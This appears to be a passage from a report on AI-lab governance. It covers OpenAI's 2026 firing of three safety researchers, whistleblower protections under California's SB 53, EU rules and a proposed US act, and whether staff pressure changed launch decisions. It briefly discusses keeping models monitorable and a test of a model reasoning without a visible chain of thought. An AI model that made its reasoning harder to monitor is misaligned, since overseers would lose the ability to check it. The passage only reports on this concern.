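Meanwhile METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should be allowed to see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of safety research, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Korbak and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

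Some weeks after The Information published its article on Astra's reasoning, OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October.

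Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. A guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

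Wang said the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. Messages from both accounts arrived in one inbox on her phone. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its objection less clear.

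### The letter of 8 October and what followed

The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for The Information and argued that they had no motive, since the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that are hard to monitor. Their argument is plausible but hard to assess, because the article also drew far more attention to the problem than their private campaign had. They also denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and said OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way.

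They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and not to make its models harder to monitor while it still relied on monitoring for safety. They also asked it to let staff discuss safety openly with outsiders, under rules that clearly stated what was allowed.

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced in full. They wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees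 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation, that Korbak and Balesni had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang had opened an email meant for someone else. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three mishandled confidential information, whether the rules were clear at the time, and whether their safety work contributed to the dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The public does not know who gave it that information, what OpenAI believes the three revealed, or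 what the further breach was. The three wrote that they had heard rumours about a board-level memo but that nobody had raised it with them.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

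OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors partly met the researchers' first request, but all three thought the terms fell well short of the access Altman had promised, according to thezvi. In early December, Alex Meinke, a head of research at Apollo, said that OpenAI was not giving his team the agreed access. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

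### Breach, retaliation or mistake

Outsiders learn little from the denials, because each side would have made them whatever had happened. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. A researcher who had leaked a secret would also have reason to deny it.

It seems more telling that all three were critics. Suppose half of the staff who regularly deal with outside safety groups openly criticize the company. If OpenAI had dismissed three of them for breaches unrelated to their views, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were critics, whereas if it was retaliating, all three would be critics by definition. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the chance of retaliation at about 89%.

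But this estimate wrongly treats the three cases as independent. The three worked on related problems, had written a paper together, and came under suspicion in the same inquiry into one outside contact. If critics tend to work together, an honest inquiry that reaches one of them will often reach the others. If the chance of an honest inquiry reaching three critics were one in two instead of one in eight, the estimate would fall to about 67%. These figures are invented, but they show why the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

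The same action can also be both dissent and a possible breach. An employee who believes METR should see more, and tells it about things it has not seen, is raising a safety concern but may also be breaking a rule. Safety staff have more chances than most employees to do both, because they handle some of a company's most sensitive findings and often need outside help to interpret them.

The inquiry may also have gone wrong. Balesni said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Dismissing someone in the honest but mistaken belief that she had leaked would be unfair, but it would not be retaliation.

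The investigators' file would help settle whether OpenAI retaliated, particularly if it showed how the company had treated engineers with no record of dissent who used disappearing messages with outside contacts. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if those engineers had kept their jobs, and much weaker if OpenAI had dismissed them too.

### Why colleagues may fall silent

A chilling effect occurs when a remaining employee holds back a concern she would otherwise have raised, for fear of being treated as a colleague was. This can happen even if the company did not intend it and the colleague's dismissal was fair.

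The employee in the opening example can't see the investigators' file either. Her *G* is $300,000 and her *K* is $2 million, and before the dismissals she saw a 5% chance of punishment. Now she thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have retaliated or told the truth. She puts her own chance of punishment at 30% if it retaliated and 5% if it told the truth, which averages 17.5%. Her expected loss is therefore $350,000, more than *G*, so she keeps quiet. She would speak again only if she thought the chance of retaliation was below 40%.

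Even if she believes the company completely, she may still be afraid. If she talks to outside evaluators every day and can't tell which of her colleagues' messages broke the rules, she may think she has a 20% chance of breaking one herself. Her expected loss is then $400,000, and the safest course is to stop writing to evaluators. Korbak and his co-authors likewise argued in their letter that if normal conduct can become grounds for dismissal within a month, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Clearer rules would help with this fear but would do little to reassure someone who suspects that the rules were a pretext.

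The evidence for a chilling effect at OpenAI comes mainly from the people it dismissed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so under their own names. The research leaders insisted that critical debates about safety took place every day.

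The Axios report on unreleased models suggests that the silence was far from complete, though its sources spoke anonymously. A company that punishes signed criticism and authorised conversations may push worried staff towards leaks. If so, OpenAI's leak inquiry may have made later leaks more likely. However, some of Axios's sources could have started talking before October, and others worked at Anthropic.

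The new assessors might not give these employees a safe alternative. OpenAI must approve which staff can speak to Apollo, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal chats. OpenAI says that they may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet. But an employee could not complain to Apollo about her managers without the company knowing. Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell the assessors "what's really going on".

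### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs from rivals and from foreign governments that might want them. Aschenbrenner complained in a memo that the company did not protect its secrets well enough. In the autumn of 2026, authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, The Free Press Journal reports. A company in this position would be careless not to investigate a leak about the design of its newest model.

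Disappearing messages make such an investigation much harder. Korbak called them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if somebody steals a phone. They also destroy the record that could clear an innocent employee. An employer who can't check what a researcher sent has to decide whether to trust him, and OpenAI described its decision as a matter of trust.

A company cannot exempt employees from its rules whenever they raise a safety concern. If it did, an employee who expected to be caught leaking could protect herself by raising a concern first.

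OpenAI may also have legitimate reasons for not explaining itself. Describing the breach could reveal the secret, invade the researchers' privacy or invite a lawsuit, and thezvi, a critic of the dismissals, accepts that it is difficult for a company to share its reasons for firing someone. He adds that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly why it fired him, and that this made the company look worse. An employer could conclude that it is safer to say less, whether or not it had retaliated.

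Much of the conflict would disappear if staff knew in advance what they could share. In October, when Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Staff can follow a rule like this much more easily than one they learn about when the company dismisses someone. But it would not have addressed Korbak and Balesni's main worry, which was about architecture.

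Outsiders can sometimes measure the danger without knowing the design. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. A company could let evaluators run such tests while a model is still in training. Staff could then cite the results without describing the architecture.

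## Whistleblower letters and what the law protects

One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. State law would probably have protected him if he had instead written to California's attorney general about a serious enough danger.

### How a disclosure differs from a leak

Unlike a leak, a whistleblower disclosure has to go to a recipient the law names and concern something the law covers, usually a suspected breach of the law and sometimes a serious danger. If it does, the employer may not punish the employee for making it, and usually cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement that would forbid it. The employee doesn't have to be right, as long as she had good reason for her belief. She could therefore be fired for sending a newspaper a memo about a model's test results, even if the law would have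 protected her for sending it to an attorney general.

Regulators usually keep whistleblower reports private, so customers and recruits do not react to them as they would to an article, but the reports still put pressure on a launch. An investigation takes up executives' time and can uncover problems the letter did not mention. A company that expects an investigation has to keep the relevant records, and destroying them can be a crime. A written warning also makes it hard for executives to claim after an accident that they did not know of the danger.

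In the earlier example, executives expect a gain of 10 and a harm of 6 from launching now. Suppose they see a 10% chance that the model will cause a serious accident, and think a dated warning would add 50 to what they pay in court if it does. The warning raises the expected harm by 5, to 11, so they wait. If they see only a 1% chance of an accident, the warning adds 0.5 and they launch.

A warning can influence executives only if they know about it. A confidential letter to a regulator protects its writer but cannot influence them until the regulator contacts the company. An employee who first sends the same warning to her managers in writing creates much of the same legal risk for the company, because a court can later demand the memo.

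Individual members of Congress can ask questions, but they normally need a committee to compel answers. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October were in the minority. Their party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, and its members have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The "Right to Warn" letter

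On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

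The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. It would let current and former staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

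The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee who loses an argument may always feel that the process has failed. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. They could also reply that a company has little reason to take internal reports seriously if employees can never take them outside the company.

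OpenAI defended its safety record and said staff already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. Neither company appears to have adopted the principles as written. The signatories did not ask anyone to delay a model, so the letter's influence on launches depends on whether it made later warnings easier to give.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's older agreements. OpenAI had already stopped using its non-disparagement clause when they complained. An SEC rule bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding people who want to report possible securities law violations to the agency.

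The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for useful reports. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and require it to inform staff of their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

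The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. This is weak evidence that the company did nothing wrong, because the SEC often closes inquiries without saying so. It had penalised other firms for similar terms, including the investment firm D. E. Shaw, which paid $10 million in 2023 over agreements that could have discouraged staff from reporting to the SEC. A similar penalty against OpenAI would have concerned its contracts and not its models.

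### California's SB 53

After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended clear whistleblower protections to make the industry more transparent. The governor signed SB 53 three months later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who happens to see an alarming result may not. Contractors do not qualify, and a legislative bill analysis lists their removal among the amendments, along with a cut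 in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that worsened the mental illness of thousands of users, one at a time, would not meet this definition.

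A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that such a danger or breach exists. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses.

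If the company punishes a whistleblower and she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. She can ask a court for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the punishment could deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court may award her legal fees.

Even modest legal protection could lead some employees to speak out. The employee in the previous section kept quiet because her expected loss was $350,000 and she valued speaking out at $300,000. If she thought she had a 15% chance of recovering the whole loss in court, her expected loss would fall to $297,500 and she would speak out, unless the legal costs or years of waiting deterred her.

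SB 53 meets only part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. It gives staff an anonymous channel to their company but not to an independent organisation. It bars contracts that prevent protected reports, but not those that forbid public criticism. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless welcomed the internal channel and the duty to inform employees of their rights.

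### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act, starting on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025.

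The directive covers more people than SB 53, including former employees, job applicants and contractors. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. Whistleblowers may report to an authority without telling the company first. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months.

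The directive also protects some public disclosures. An employee may go public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success. This protection is close to the last of the four "Right to Warn" principles.

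The directive protects people who report a suspected breach, so reporting a danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and reduce serious risks, so a researcher can often argue that a badly tested release breaks the Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from a company's models.

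The main difficulty is geographical, because the directive works through member states' own laws and a researcher in San Francisco probably could not rely on it in a Californian court. SB 53 would not protect her either if she wrote to the AI Office, which is neither the state attorney general nor a US federal authority.

### The proposed federal act

Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law generally protects private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which leaves out most warnings about AI safety.

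The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Chuck Grassley, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also cover reports of security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo.

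Staff could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, their supervisors, or others at the company with the power to investigate or act. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

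Senator Chuck Grassley bases his case for the bill partly on agreements like those in the SEC complaint. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms discourage reports to the government, and cites a letter of support from 22 groups.

The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

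The defence bill was also unfinished in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Could Congress displace the state protections?

Grassley's bill contains no clause that overrides state law, but another federal proposal might override some state laws. In June 2026 two members of the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one of the two members said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that the draft included its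 own whistleblower protections.

The draft was later split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower section will depend on the final wording. A court might treat the section's ban on retaliation as employment law and leave it in place. But an employee who reports that a company has broken its safety framework relies on SB 53's requirement that companies follow one. If Congress overrode that requirement, she would have to show a catastrophic danger instead.

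In December 2025, President Trump also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress by ordering federal agencies to identify and challenge those the administration considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

### A launch planned for next week

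Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that her company will release a model in a week. Her team asked for three weeks to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks and was given four days. The launch is lawful, and the company's published framework sets no minimum time for tests.

Whether SB 53 protects her depends on what she can say about the danger. If the model broke into a simulated hospital network without human help during those four days, she can describe an attack that might kill more than 50 people. She will struggle to show a specific and substantial danger if she can say only that nobody knows whether the model is safe. Rushed testing therefore makes a launch riskier and also deprives staff of the evidence they need for legal protection.

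The table shows how her position depends on whom she tells. The European column applies if she works in an EU country, and the last column applies if Congress passes Grassley's bill.

| Recipient | SB 53, lawful launch | SB 53, framework broken | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | If she reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes | If she reasonably suspects a breach, preferably through the official channel | If she reasonably sees a substantial and specific danger |
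| Board | Same, if directors count as having authority over her | Probably | Same as for a manager | Probably, on the same condition |
| State attorney general | If she reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes, in California | No | Probably, on the same condition |
| EU AI Office | No | No | If she reasonably suspects a breach | Unclear |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | No, unless it runs the company's reporting channel | Probably not |
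| Journalist | No | No | As a last resort or in an emergency | No |

Suppose the framework had promised three weeks of testing. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so cutting the testing short would break the law. The researcher would no longer have to show that the model is dangerous, only that she has reasonable cause to believe the company broke its promise. Colleagues outside the safety team could report the breach too, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations to the government or to a manager with authority over them. Neither the researcher nor her colleagues would gain protection for talking to a journalist.

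Few frameworks make promises this precise. Stelling and colleagues found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and a promise to test "as appropriate" is hard to break. A company can also change its promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework with a justification, so it could apparently drop the three-week rule on Thursday, launch on Monday and publish its justification the next month. The law would still forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

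In the EU, the researcher would have stronger grounds for suspecting a breach if the company had broken its framework, because companies can use their frameworks to show that they comply with the AI Act. Calling a journalist would be riskier. With a week left, she could not wait three months for an authority to respond, so she would have to rely on an exception, such as imminent danger, and a court might decide after the article appeared that the exception did not apply.

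Under the proposed US act, a company that broke its own framework would not in itself be breaking federal law, but the breach could help show that it had failed to respond to a danger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects staff at a listed company such as Anthropic if they reasonably believe that executives misled investors about safety tests and report this to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

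### Why the launch can still go ahead

Even if all these laws protected the researcher, the company could still launch on Monday. An EU authority has seven days just to acknowledge her report. A California court could order the company to take her back, but SB 53 contains no procedure for delaying a model. The maximum fine for failing to follow a framework, $1 million per violation, is 0.5% of the $200 million a delay cost in the earlier hypothetical example.

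Some recipients also have powers that could affect the model itself. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In June 2026, new export controls from the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The administration lifted them at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). No whistleblower is known to have prompted the controls, but they show that officials can remove a model from the market if they are alarmed enough.

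The same month, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A researcher who wrote to the reviewing agency during that period would reach officials who were already examining the model. SB 53 would protect her if she met its other conditions, since the agency is a federal authority. A letter sent then would probably be more useful than one sent in the last week before launch, when an official would have only days to understand a technical complaint and find a legal power to act on it.

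### Reporting inside the company

An internal report has the best chance of reaching decision-makers before the launch. Whether it works depends on who receives it, how quickly they must act, and whether staff trust the promise of anonymity.

The available evaluations are not encouraging, though they mostly assess written policies. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks they examined a median score of 20% for risk governance. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check a complaint without reporting to the managers responsible for the launch. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after press reports about its restrictive exit terms.

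A published policy lets employees and outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but it does not show how the company treats reports. None of the companies appears to publish how many safety reports it receives, how long it takes to answer them, or how often a report changes a launch. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, but the summary will not cover complaints that stay inside a company.

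SB 53's timetable for the internal channel is also too slow for a launch decision. A researcher who reports a problem a week before a release may not get her first update until three weeks after it, and the directors may not see her report for three months. A company could fix this by sending any report about a pending launch to the board's safety committee within a day. At OpenAI, the directors would then hear the objection while they could still reverse the decision.

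Anonymity is harder to provide. If only five people have seen a test result, executives who read a complaint about it have a one-in-five chance of guessing who wrote it, and a better chance if they remember who objected in the last meeting. Sharing results with more staff would make the writer harder to identify, but it would also increase the risk of a leak.

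## Whether staff pressure changed particular decisions

If an anonymous internal report persuades executives to delay a launch, outsiders will probably never hear of it. They can only examine cases in which the staff's objections became public. Even then, the company may have had other reasons for what it did, so it is worth putting the same five questions to each case:

1. Did staff make a specific demand before the company decided?
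2. Did the people who decided know about the demand?
3. Did the decision move the way staff wanted?
4. Do documents, or the people who decided, give the pressure as a reason?
5. Would another cause have been enough by itself?

If executives heard an objection only after deciding, it cannot have changed their decision, although they may have anticipated the objection. Most executives would prefer to say they had planned a change all along, so an admission that they gave way is strong evidence that pressure worked, while the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

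The question about other causes is often the hardest. Let *a* be the probability that the company would have made the same decision without the pressure, and *b* the probability with it. As long as pressure never makes the decision less likely, the chance that it was necessary, once the decision has been made, is

(*b* − *a*) / *b*.

If staff raise the chance of a delay from 10% to 70% and the delay happens, there is an 86% chance that the company would not have delayed without them. If a failed safety test has already made a delay 90% likely and staff raise that to 95%, that chance is only 5%, even if they campaigned hard.

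Below, an effect of staff pressure is "shown" if staff made the demand before the decision, the company moved towards what they wanted, and the decision-makers linked the decision to the demand. It is "plausible" if the order and direction fit but another cause might explain the decision on its own. It is "unsupported" if the known evidence points to another cause or the company did the opposite. It is "unknown" if the relevant facts are not public.

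### Google and the Pentagon

The best example of staff changing a decision at an AI developer concerns Google's contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven. Google began the work in 2017, using AI to identify objects in drone footage. The New York Times reported in April 2018 that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare.

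By mid-May nearly 4,000 people had signed, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, and about a dozen had resigned, according to Gizmodo. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

The staff had sent the chief executive a specific demand about two months earlier. Google gave them most of what they wanted, although it kept working on Maven until the contract ended. Gizmodo also reported that Greene told the meeting the backlash had been terrible for the company. That account is second-hand, and the backlash came from journalists and academics as well as staff. But the staff protest had driven much of the coverage, and no other explanation as strong has emerged.

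Maven was also cheap to give up. Google's managers told staff it was worth $9 million, though internal emails obtained by reporters put it at $15 million and suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. If replacing an engineer cost Google $300,000, and each of the 4,000 signatories had a 1% chance of leaving over the contract, Google would have expected to lose $12 million, more than the $9 million contract was worth even if all of it was profit. For the expected loss to exceed $250 million, each signatory's chance of leaving would have had to be about 21%.

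A company has far more to lose by delaying its flagship model, which brings in customers and supports its other products, than Google did by letting its Pentagon contract end. Google also announced its decision nine months before the contract ended, so it did not have to break a promise to the Pentagon. A tester who learns of a worrying result a week before a launch and wants a delay has to ask executives to disappoint customers almost immediately.

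Opponents of Maven could also recruit supporters more easily than staff who object to a model launch. Anyone at Google could decide whether they objected to military work without seeing a confidential document, whereas only a few people may understand the test results on a new model. Staff who fear that a model is dangerous also gain much less from a delay if a rival releases an equally dangerous one, while those who wanted Google to stay out of warfare got what they wanted even if another contractor took over.

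Google's staff were less successful in 2026, when the company signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay by the researcher Turner, describes his efforts to stop the deal from inside. He tried to make it harder for Google to sign, made his case to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch, and wrote to the chief executive. According to Turner, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and nobody evaluated the framework he proposed. Google then signed the deal quietly.

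Turner had put a specific demand to senior people before the decision, so the campaign began under the same conditions as the Maven protest. One difference was that refusing the Pentagon had probably become riskier. Turner writes that the Pentagon was trying to intimidate Anthropic at the time, and Google's executives could see what might happen to a company that resisted.

### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

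In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults generate erotica. The feature was due in December, but that month he declared a "code red" and told teams to focus on the core product until the first quarter of 2026, as Shrivastava reported in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In January OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a user is a minor, which the feature would need.

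OpenAI postponed the feature again in March. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now" and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI later put the feature on hold indefinitely. As of 6 September, the feature had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

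The best-known internal opponent of the feature was Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, whom OpenAI fired early in 2026. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination, not for her opposition, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had also objected to the feature, The Wall Street Journal reported.

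Executives probably knew about these objections, since Beiermeister was a senior manager and the company had appointed the advisers itself. The decision eventually went the way the critics wanted, but no public document shows exactly what Beiermeister asked for, or that anyone threatened to leave over it. OpenAI did not cite the objections as a reason for either delay. Its remark about getting the experience right could refer to her concerns, but it could equally refer to technical problems, since the new system had mistaken some adults for teenagers.

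Causes other than staff pressure could have been enough. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that investors were worried about the feature, and they had good reason to be. People had used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including minors, which led to threats of legal action and bans in some regions. OpenAI already faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides.

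OpenAI's cancellation of Sora, its video app, is an even better reason to doubt that staff opposition was decisive. OpenAI scrapped Sora and ended a $1 billion partnership with Disney less than a week before it confirmed the indefinite hold. It said that both the cancellation and the hold were meant to help it drop what it called "side quests" and concentrate on products for businesses. There is no known staff campaign against Sora, so the new strategy was apparently reason enough to end a project.

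Internal opposition could still have influenced which projects OpenAI treated as side quests. A feature that several managers and advisers dislike is easier to drop than one everyone supports. Suppose the new strategy and the worried investors alone created a 60% chance that OpenAI would shelve the feature, and internal opposition raised that to 75%. If OpenAI then shelved it, there would be a one-in-five chance that it would not have done so without the opposition. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an effect is plausible but unproven.

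Beiermeister's dismissal doesn't show whether staff pressure changed OpenAI's decision. If OpenAI dismissed her to remove an obstacle to the launch, it is odd that the company abandoned the launch soon afterwards. But it could have punished her in the winter and changed its mind in the spring for commercial reasons.

### Astra's pause

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are a harder test because Astra was its flagship model. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 18 August it announced a pause in some of its model work. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that this may have been the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber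 concerns.

Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, told Axios at the time that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". Andrew Freedman, who leads the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025.

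In Freedman's argument, staff have leverage because executives expect resignations, so no one has to make an explicit threat. This is plausible, but he runs an outside organisation and did not claim to know why executives had acted. Axios did not say that any of the four had left because of Astra. Their departures could have made executives more anxious to keep the remaining safety staff, but also removed senior people who might have resisted a launch. Many AI researchers signed the July petition for government action, but it made no demand about Astra. No specific staff demand for the August pause is publicly known.

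The rating is a simpler explanation than staff pressure. If executives believed the evaluations, OpenAI's framework gave them reason to pause, and ignoring it would have exposed the company to legal and political trouble. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* also attributed the slower release to the possibility that the model would cross the threshold.

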